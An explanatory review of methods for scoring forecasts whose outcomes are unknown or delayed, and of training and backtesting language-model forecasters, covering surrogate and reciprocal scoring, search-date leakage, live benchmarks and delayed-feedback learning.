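| The truth itself | 0.09 | 0.49 | 84 |
| e₀ = 0.1, e₁ = 0.2 | −0.024 | 0.547 | 198 |
| e₀ = e₁ = 0.4 | −0.71 | 1.29 | 2,484 |

If the error rates add up to 1, the signal carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

### Estimating error rates without the truth

When no outside signal exists, Liu and Chen use the report of a randomly chosen peer and estimate the error rates from how often peers' reports match. Each question goes to three people. If they give probabilities, the organiser randomly converts each one to a yes or no, so a 70% forecast becomes a yes 70% of the time.

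Suppose 38% of single reports are yes, two reports on the same question are both yes 26.2% of the time, and three are all yes 20.54% of the time. If people's errors are independent, only one mixture fits these numbers. Each person says yes with probability 0.8 on 40% of the questions and with probability 0.1 on the other 60%.

The two remaining explanations are that 40% of the claims are true and people are mostly right, or that 60% are true and people are mostly wrong. Both would produce the same reports, so the organiser must learn from another source whether more or less than half of the claims are true. If less than half are true, the error rates are e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.2.

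Liu and Chen prove that, with enough questions and people, honest reporting is each person's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information. The proof assumes that each person's error rates and reporting strategy stay the same across questions, and that people's errors are independent given the truth.

They tested the method on seven sets of human judgments with known answers. On one set of questions about US state capitals, the estimated error rates matched the true ones exactly, at 45% and 22%. On general knowledge, the true rates were 49% and 45%, barely better than chance, but the estimates were 35% and 31%. On skin lesions, the estimates were also about 15 points too low. Shared errors would have this effect, because they make people agree more often. Across the seven sets, the typical error in a person's average Brier score ranged from about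 0.04 to 0.14, and 0.14 is enough to confuse a good forecaster with a mediocre one.

### Surrogate scores in Replication Markets

Replication Markets used surrogate scoring to award its monthly prizes. The team divided each month's claims into 30 batches and paid the top scorers in each. Liu and colleagues saw participation rise after they gave out prizes, but they acknowledge that without outcomes they can't say much about whether the winners were the best forecasters.

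*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's first survey, in which 226 people forecast replication rates for SCORE as a whole, for six fields and for five periods. The 24 people with the best surrogate scores shared $960. The surrogate-based survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.935 with prices in a prediction market on the same 12 questions. This is weak evidence for surrogate scoring, because the plain survey average had a slightly higher correlation, 0.957, and many people took part in both the survey and the market.

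SCORE's results show that forecasting methods can agree with each other and still be wrong. Both methods were close on the overall rate, forecasting 49% and 47% when 49.3% of papers replicated. But both also predicted that economics would have the highest rate of the six fields and education the lowest, and the order was the reverse.

| | Surrogate-based forecast | Market forecast | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
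| Economics | 65% | 57% | 42.5% |
| Education | 38% | 39% | 63.1% |

SCORE completed few replications in either field, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is simpler. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two separate teams, and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and reach a sensible answer, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

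Any shared answer could satisfy this logic, including one that took no effort. If everyone expects everyone else to write down zero, nobody gains by doing research. Karger and colleagues show that these effortless solutions disappear if people know that at least one participant always works hard and believe that hard work leads everyone to the same answer.

They tested the method on questions that did have outcomes. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online answered ten questions about 30 June, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They were randomly assigned to three groups, which differed in how members could win one of five $100 prizes. One group competed on accuracy, another competed on how close their answers were to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel, and a control group entered a random draw. The table gives errors relative to the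 control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, which were the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on accuracy (p = 0.40) and clearly better than no scoring (p = 0.001). On the full range of forecasts, it did slightly worse than scoring on accuracy (p = 0.03).

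The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Reciprocal scoring was worse on average best-guess error by 0.06, give or take about 0.13, while the whole benefit of scoring on accuracy was only 0.18. The experiment also tested an easy case. Participants predicted the forecasts of a panel they knew to be skilled, the events were less than a month away, and the organisers linked to past data for each question.

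In August 2020, Karger and colleagues applied the method to questions without outcomes. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The organisers told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately. Otherwise a forecaster might have predicted more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments impose mandates when a pandemic is bad.

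The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies by expected lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They expected a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 that year, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest. Later research supported the forecasters' view that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings would do relatively little, but several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than their ranking implied.

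The teams also forecast how many people would die if no new policy were introduced, and those forecasts could be checked. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Teams can therefore agree closely on which policies work best while greatly underestimating deaths.

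In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by an average of 15%.

### Self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring compares people who can't see each other's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market in which each trader sees every earlier forecast, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. It works as follows:

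1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees the earlier forecasts, combines them with what she knows herself, and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small probability α.
3. When it closes, each trader except the last k earns or loses money according to whether she moved the forecast towards the final one.
4. The last k traders get a flat fee.

If the previous forecast was q, a trader reports p and the final forecast is r, her payment is

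r log(p/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

Without the flat fee, a trader near the end could influence the forecast that determines her own pay. If she exaggerates, the next trader may believe her, which would move the final forecast closer to her exaggeration. Her report matters less when more traders with independent information come after her. Suppose each trader has a yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time. By the formula in the paper, honesty is strictly the best policy if at least six more clues arrive before the end. If clues come in finer grades, traders can distort their reports slightly, and k has to be larger.

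Because the market closes at random, no trader knows whether she is among the last k. With k = 6 and α = 1/56, an average of 56 traders take part, and each has about a 10% chance of getting the flat fee whatever she says.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy for each trader if she expects the others to be honest, under five assumptions:

- Traders are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other.
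- They all start from the same beliefs about how clues relate to the truth.
- Different clues lead to different probabilities, so that others can work out a trader's clue from her report.
- Clues are independent once the truth is given.
- Every clue is at least somewhat informative, and none is close to conclusive.

If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and everyone earns zero, which removes the main attraction of lazy agreement. Everyone could still swap yes and no within the rules, though Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible. They also assume that forecasters acquire clues without effort or expense. The paper contains no experiment, and they conclude that empirical tests are the most important next step.

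### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that they can reward an error that everyone shares. Suppose that, of 100 claims, everyone correctly judges 30 to be true and 60 to be false, but wrongly believes the other 10 because of one famous, mistaken paper. People's answers then match perfectly, so surrogate scoring estimates that they make no errors. A forecaster who has found the mistake and gives those 10 claims a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 on each, instead of the 0.01 she deserves. Someone who repeats the mistake and gives them a 90% chance gets 0.01.

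No formula can fix this using the answers alone. If people would give the same answers whether the famous paper was right or wrong, any score calculated from those answers would also be the same. Liu and Chen's method can correct for people who are often wrong, even more than half the time on one kind of question, but only if their errors are independent of one another.

Karger and colleagues reply that the solution is to choose good forecasters. Superforecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so assuming that they are biased wouldn't improve a participant's score. That helps against careless errors, but skilled people can still make the same mistake. In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI's chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. A forecaster who had given AI an even chance would have been closer to the truth but would have lost money under reciprocal scoring.

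A forecaster may also ignore evidence she thinks the other team hasn't seen. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5%. But if each has a 1% chance, the team misses it 61% of the time. Even if one person finds it, her discovery matters only if she can persuade enough teammates to move the median.

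Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* raises the same problem with the COVID-19 study. Two teams could agree with each other, and with later research, simply because both had copied the results of the best-known paper on the subject.

A dissenter has a better chance in a self-resolving market, because later traders see her forecast and may learn from it. The theory assumes that they can infer what she knows from the number alone. If she moves the forecast from 80% to 10%, real traders might decide that she is wrong and move it back, and she would lose money.

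In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that these scores are imperfect proxies and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias or help predict real outcomes. They recommend pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters get feedback within days and researchers can eventually compare the two scores. Where some outcomes can be checked, a random audit is a more direct test. Checking 20 of the 100 claims at random would find, on average, two of the ten shared mistakes.

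### Consistency checks

A forecaster's answers can also be checked for contradictions without an outcome or other people. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2040 than by 2050. The probability of A must equal P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B).

Forecasts that contradict each other can't all be right. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance. At least one of those forecasts must be off by 10 points or more. Her two Brier scores will add up to 0.52 whoever wins, and she could have guaranteed a better total of 0.50 by giving each candidate a 50% chance. A trader could also sell her contracts on both candidates at 60 cents each, pay out $1 on the winner, and keep 20 cents.

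But a forecaster who gives the certain winner 10% and the certain loser 90% passes the consistency check. So does one who knows nothing about the candidates and gives each of them 50% in every such election. Paying forecasters for consistency alone would therefore pay uninformed forecasters as much as informed ones.

Consistency checks suit language models because a program can generate thousands of related questions and the model can answer each without seeing the others. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse, which is impossible. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured contradictions by how much a trader could earn from them, and found that models with fewer contradictions tended to have better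 Brier scores once the outcomes were known. More capable models may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also published a set of consistency questions about events up to 2028, which will allow a longer test as the outcomes become known.

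## How well do past cases with known outcomes serve for training and testing AI?

A researcher who doesn't want to wait years for outcomes can use questions that have already resolved. She picks a past date, gives a language model only the information that people had then, asks for a forecast, and scores it against what happened next. This is called backtesting. She only has to look up the outcomes, and thousands are available at once.

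Backtesting suits language models because their knowledge stops when their training does. If an event happened the following month, the researcher knows the outcome but the model doesn't. Backtesting works less well for people, who can't forget the news they have read.

### Future-as-Label

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used old news to train a forecasting model. They used only articles from before a chosen date to generate yes-or-no questions about later events. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then read later articles and determined each outcome. They dropped any question it couldn't settle with high confidence.

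This left 5,620 questions, with waits of days to several weeks. They used 5,120 for training, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and kept 500 from February 2025 onwards for testing. They also tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

The model was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each question it wrote four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability p that the event would happen. The reward was log p if it did and log(1 − p) if it didn't. Training reinforced the chains that scored above the average of the four.

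Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the four forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. These are the rewards after subtracting the average:

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| 60% | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.22 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

On any single question, one of the two extreme forecasts gets the highest reward, whatever the outcome. The honest forecast gets the highest reward only on average over many questions, so this kind of training needs a lot of them.

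The table compares the trained model with three baselines. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures.

| | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
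| Same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

Training cut the model's Brier score on Metaculus questions by 27% and put it ahead of a model seven times its size. But its starting score was poor, given that always answering 50% scores 0.25. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 30% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve yes. If that held for these 293 questions, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, so the model could have made much of its gain just by learning that most proposed events don't happen. The trained model did better than 0.21, so it probably learned something more.

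Mistakes in deciding outcomes also affect what the model learns. Paleka and colleagues show that when some outcomes are decided wrongly at random, a forecaster who avoids extreme probabilities gets a better logarithmic score than one who reports the true probabilities.

### Other systems trained on resolved questions

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. The model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, then a leading model.

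In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, because yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by luck. They generated about 745,000 draft questions from 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183. The model gives an answer and its confidence q, and scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

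If an answer has a chance p of being right, a model that states p as its confidence earns p² on average. A guess with a 5% chance therefore earns only 0.0025, so the model gains little by guessing. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of cases. Adding one point for each correct answer cut that to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so stating p still earns the most on average. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, scored better than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 questions from May to August 2025.

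Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3. The gain from training was about seven points when the model received research prepared in advance, but only three without it.

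*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let a model run its own searches during training. It used 2,113 Polymarket questions, with forecast dates 7 to 90 days before resolution, and hid the market price from the model. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 (lower is better) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 at about 20 times the cost, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, and worse than Polymarket's traders, who scored 0.189.

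*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices of heavily traded markets than on final outcomes. A price of 70 cents is a less noisy signal than a single yes or no, but a model trained this way also learns the traders' mistakes.

### Predicting which research idea works

Researchers can also backtest predictions of research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after June 2024, the model's stated knowledge cutoff. With a search tool limited to older papers, the system was right 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1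 was right about half the time.

The next test used 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Accuracy was 63.6% (21 of 33).

Chance could explain the drop. A system that is right 77% of the time would get 21 or fewer right out of 33 about 6% of the time. But random guessing would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of any skill.

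The subject may also affect accuracy. All the unpublished projects were about ways of prompting language models. The system got 64.4% of 45 difficult published pairs about language processing right, almost the same as its accuracy on the unpublished ones. A majority vote of five human experts got 48.9% of the same pairs right.

A third possibility is that published papers contain hints about which idea won. New methods that fail often go unpublished, so a model can do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won, which counts against this shortcut. They also had a language model suggest other superficial traits, such as mathematical complexity, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81% when the winner had more of the trait and 68.5% when it didn't, so the system may rely on such traits to some extent.

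The 33 pairs are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Someone choosing between untested ideas should still give more weight to the lower figure, because it comes from ideas that no one had selected for success.

### Outcomes already in the model

A backtest is misleading if the model's training data included the outcome. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but this doesn't guarantee that the model has no later information. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and its answer was that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That might have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

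The safest start date for test questions is the model's release date. Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official training cutoff, so they tested only on events after its release in April 2025. The test questions in *Future-as-Label* start in February 2025, so Qwen3's original training data may include some of the outcomes. That would help the model both before and after the paper's further training, so the scores are more doubtful than the gain from that training.

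Training questions can also reveal each other's answers. A model trained on who won an election can infer who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues object that the model is then trained only on short-range forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

### Search results from the future

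Many researchers let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these date filters on about 390 Metaculus questions, with roughly 100 pages for each, and used a language model to judge the pages.

| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
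|---|---|---|
| gave away major later information | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some publishers had updated old pages. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had wrong dates or showed an old article beside links to recent news. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war shows that there was none by 2024.

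The effect on scores was large. On 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer, GPT-OSS-120B got these Brier scores:

| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leaks | 0.108 |

On these questions, leaks made a model that was hardly better than a coin toss look like an excellent forecaster. Pages without leaks barely improved its forecasts.

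Removing leaky pages doesn't solve the whole problem. It can make a question easier, because a page may have contained evidence pointing the wrong way before it was updated. Search engines also rank old pages by what people care about now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic.

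A fixed archive avoids edited pages. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question resolved. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes another solution, training only on questions that are still open, so that no search can find the answer. These questions have no outcomes yet on which to base a reward, so a second model grades the reasoning.

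Old forecasts can also leak to a model. If the model finds a market's price, its score partly measures the traders' skill. In tests by Afifi and colleagues, hiding the price worsened the Brier scores of four leading models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the gain from training.

### Questions written with hindsight

Questions written after the event tend to be about things that happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a dataset generated from news articles that includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand. They subjectively estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way.

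One test of how much such questions reveal about their answers used a small language model from 2021, trained on part of the dataset and given no news. It reached 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%, but only 55% on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, where guessing gets 50%.

Hindsight also harms training when it leaks answers into the questions. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the leaked answers. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

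Question sets built from news archives also leave out questions that people would have asked at the time. In 2024, a forecaster might reasonably have predicted a company's revenue for late 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, the answer is zero, but few later articles would prompt anyone to write the question.

### Only quick questions are available

A clean backtest can use only the time between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present, which is often about a year or less. Testing a model on questions that take ten years to resolve would require one trained on nothing written in the past ten years. Some long-term questions resolve early, but those that do are biased towards one answer. For example, the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to her hundredth birthday could resolve early only as "no".

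Paleka and colleagues found that the window for backtesting is shrinking, because developers train on more recent data and replace models sooner. That leaves fewer questions to test on and less time between each question and its outcome. If developers start updating their models continuously, backtesting the latest ones may become impossible.

### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so neither the model nor a search engine can contain the outcome. On ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days. Early results on automatically generated questions take about ten days.

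In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. A system can also do well on the platform questions by looking up the current market price.

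Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same current questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

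Luck still affects the results of live tests. Many outcomes in a given year depend on a few big events, such as a presidential election. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain has about an even chance of getting all the related questions right, and may then beat a system whose probabilities reflected the uncertainty. With enough entrants, the winner in any one period is likely to have treated an uncertain event as certain. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, so that the same election doesn't affect them all.

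Bosse and colleagues combined live and past cases. They saved web research on their 1,499 questions in October 2025, before most of the outcomes were known. Other models could then forecast from the same research without searching a web that had since changed. Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the research was done, got a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. Later models can also use the saved research, as long as their training data stop before the events.

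### From weeks to years

Nearly all the training and testing described so far uses questions that resolve within about three months. Nobody seems to have trained a model on such questions and then scored it on forecasts that took years to resolve. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, with two models trained to forecast stocks. Higher scores are better.

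| | Shorter horizons | Longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

The larger trained model led on shorter horizons but fell behind on longer ones. This suggests a specialized model's advantage may not last, although stock prices are an unusual subject.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested whether models with greater general ability also forecast better at different horizons. The researchers asked each model for a range of possible values and scored the whole range, which amounts to adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold. The table shows the correlation between a model's general ability and its accuracy.

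| Forecasts of | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated strategy game | 0.67 | −0.42 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |
| US house prices from December 2005 | – | −0.67 (3 years) |

The more capable models did worse at long horizons. They were better at detecting accelerating growth and extended it further, so their upper estimates were much too high when the growth stopped. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end Brazil's 1980s hyperinflation, but its middle estimates were still about seven million times too high.

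More capable models aren't worse at every kind of long forecast. They did better when growth was steady instead of accelerating, even if a crash followed, and on long-horizon yes-or-no questions in the strategy game. The real data usually came without labels, which kept the models from using memorized outcomes but also removed information that a real forecaster would have. Naming the country and start date of COVID-19 data turned the correlation positive, perhaps because the models drew on general patterns in epidemics, or perhaps because they had memorized the course of this one.

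*FOReCAst* (2025) found no steady decline in accuracy as events got further from a model's training cutoff. But some of the models it tested were as old as GPT-2, and a model's accuracy can't fall much if it forecasts poorly to begin with.

Chandak and colleagues also checked their model's forecasts of events up to 2028 for contradictions, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Their paper reports that training reduced contradictions by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but their blog post *OpenForecaster* gives overall reductions of only 15% and 4%. In the blog post's figures, training made the model more likely to contradict itself about an event and its opposite.

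Researchers can run a direct test without first training a new model, because the weights of the models from *Future-as-Label* and from Chandak and colleagues are public and will not change. If researchers write three-year questions now and save the current evidence with them, they can run these models at any time and score the forecasts at the end of 2029.

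## How can AI training proceed when outcomes take longer than the training cycle?

Training on past cases works for questions that resolve within weeks or months. Advice about a career, a building or a research programme may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that gave it.

### How many outcomes arrive in time

Suppose outcomes arrive at a constant rate and take three years on average, and a developer replaces its model every six months. If an answer the model gives on its first day will eventually get an outcome, the chance that the outcome arrives before the model is replaced is 1 − e^(−0.5/3), or 15%. If only half of all answers ever get an outcome, 8% of first-day answers have a label by then.

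| Time until the next model | Eventual outcomes known | All answers with a label, if half ever resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5% | 3% |
| 6 months | 15% | 8% |
| 1 year | 28% | 14% |
| 3 years | 63% | 32% |
| 7 years | 90% | 45% |

Later answers have less time. For answers spread evenly over the six months, the two figures fall to 8% and 4%.

Leading developers often release models more than once every six months. QbitAI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and by mid-November Epoch AI was assessing its successor in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. With about two months between versions, only 5% of eventual outcomes would arrive in time to train the next one. A developer can save late labels to train later models, but collecting 90% of all labels would take seven years, or 14 releases at one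 every six months.

### Labels for an older model

A late label also describes what an older model did. If the label is a fact about the world, such as who won an election, a developer can still use it to grade any model's forecast. But if a company followed the old model's advice and the label is the money it lost, nobody knows what would have happened if it had followed the new model's advice.

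Developers can give more weight to old cases that resemble what the new model would do, but this quickly shrinks the effective sample. Suppose the old model recommended option A in 90% of cases and option B in 10%, while the new one recommends A in 20% and B in 80%. Each old outcome for B then counts eight times and each one for A about 0.2 times. Since a few B cases carry most of the weight, 100 old outcomes are worth about as much as 16 new ones. For a plan that involves five such choices, about 11,000 old outcomes are worth as much as one new one.

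### When no label may mean "not yet"

Advertisers face a smaller version of this problem when they predict whether someone who sees or clicks on an advertisement will buy the product, because the sale can come weeks later. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) describes a dataset in which about 59% of sales came on the first day and the rest over the following weeks. Waiting 30 days to learn the outcomes makes the predictions out of date, but counting every click that hasn't yet led to a sale as a "no" makes them too low.

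Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed fitting two models together, one for the probability p that a sale will ever happen and one for the delay. If sales that will happen arrive at a constant rate λ, each case adds one of two terms to the calculation:

- pλe^(−λd) if a sale came after a delay d.
- 1 − p + pe^(−λt) if no sale has come after time t.

The second term is the chance that no sale will ever happen plus the chance that one will happen but hasn't yet. This is the cure-model formula, with a sale in place of a relapse. Training fits p and λ to make the whole record as probable as possible, and both can depend on the user and the advertisement.

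Once the model has these values, it can estimate what a missing label means. The chance that an unlabelled case will still become a yes is

pe^(−λt) / (1 − p + pe^(−λt)).

Suppose 40% of cases eventually become a yes, and those cases do so at a rate of 0.5 a year. A case without a label after six months has a 34% chance of eventually becoming a yes. That chance falls to 20% after two years and 5% after five years.

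Out of 1,000 such cases, 253 would have a recorded yes after two years. A system that counted all the others as "no" would learn a rate of 25% instead of 40%. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) corrects for this by reweighting the examples. Here, each recorded yes would count 1.58 times and each of the others 0.80 times, which restores the totals to 400 yeses and 600 noes.

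When late labels arrive, developers may not need to retrain the model from scratch. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, estimate how the new labels would have changed the model's parameters, then adjust the parameters directly.

These methods suit advertising because an advertiser can check within about a month whether the estimated delays were right. When outcomes take years, that check comes too late, and the early data look the same whether many positive outcomes are arriving slowly or a few are arriving quickly.

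### What theory proves about delayed rewards

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how much delay costs a system that makes one decision after another. They measure its regret, which is the total reward from the best fixed strategy in hindsight minus the reward the system actually earned. Let G be the largest number of decisions that are waiting for feedback at any one time. The cost of delay depends on how the rewards arise:

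- In a stochastic problem, each option's rewards come from a distribution that never changes, like a slot machine with constant odds. Delay adds to the regret. For each worse option, the extra regret is at most G times the gap between its average reward and the best option's.
- In an adversarial problem, the rewards can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the learner. Delay multiplies the bound on the regret. If the bound without delay grows as the square root of the number of decisions, delay multiplies it by √(G + 1).

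Suppose a system chooses between two options 10,000 times and would have a regret of 100 if feedback were immediate. If feedback is delayed so that up to 99 decisions are waiting for it at once, the regret rises to at most about 110 in a stochastic problem where the options differ by 0.1 on average, while the bound rises to 1,000 in an adversarial problem.

The proofs use simple algorithms. For stochastic problems, the system stores feedback in a separate queue for each option, and an ordinary learning algorithm draws from the queues as if the feedback had just arrived. For adversarial problems, the system runs several copies of the algorithm, and each copy waits for feedback on its last decision before it makes another.

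The stochastic result guarantees almost nothing within the lifetime of a model that is soon replaced. It puts a fixed limit on the extra regret, which matters less as decisions accumulate, but such a model makes too few decisions to benefit. If it makes 1,000 decisions a day and feedback takes three years on average, it will make about 182,500 decisions in six months, and about 92% of them will still have no feedback at the end. The limit on the extra regret is then nearly as large as the regret from choosing the worse option every time.

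The stochastic result also assumes that delays are unrelated to outcomes, which is false if bad outcomes are reported sooner than good ones. If some feedback never arrives, G keeps growing and the guarantee no longer holds, even in the long run. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) studies decisions in Chapelle's setting, where a missing sale may be late or may never come. Joulani and colleagues can prove that delay must hurt performance this much only when the learner finds out how every option would have done, so better algorithms might reduce the harm in other cases.

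### The surrogate index

If the real outcome comes too late, a developer can try to predict it from early signs. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper that first circulated in 2019, combine several early measurements into one prediction. The method has three steps:

1. Take an older dataset that contains the early measurements and the long-term outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measurements and people's background characteristics.
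2. Run a new experiment, collect the early measurements, and use the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome.
3. Compare the average prediction in the treated group with the average in the control group.

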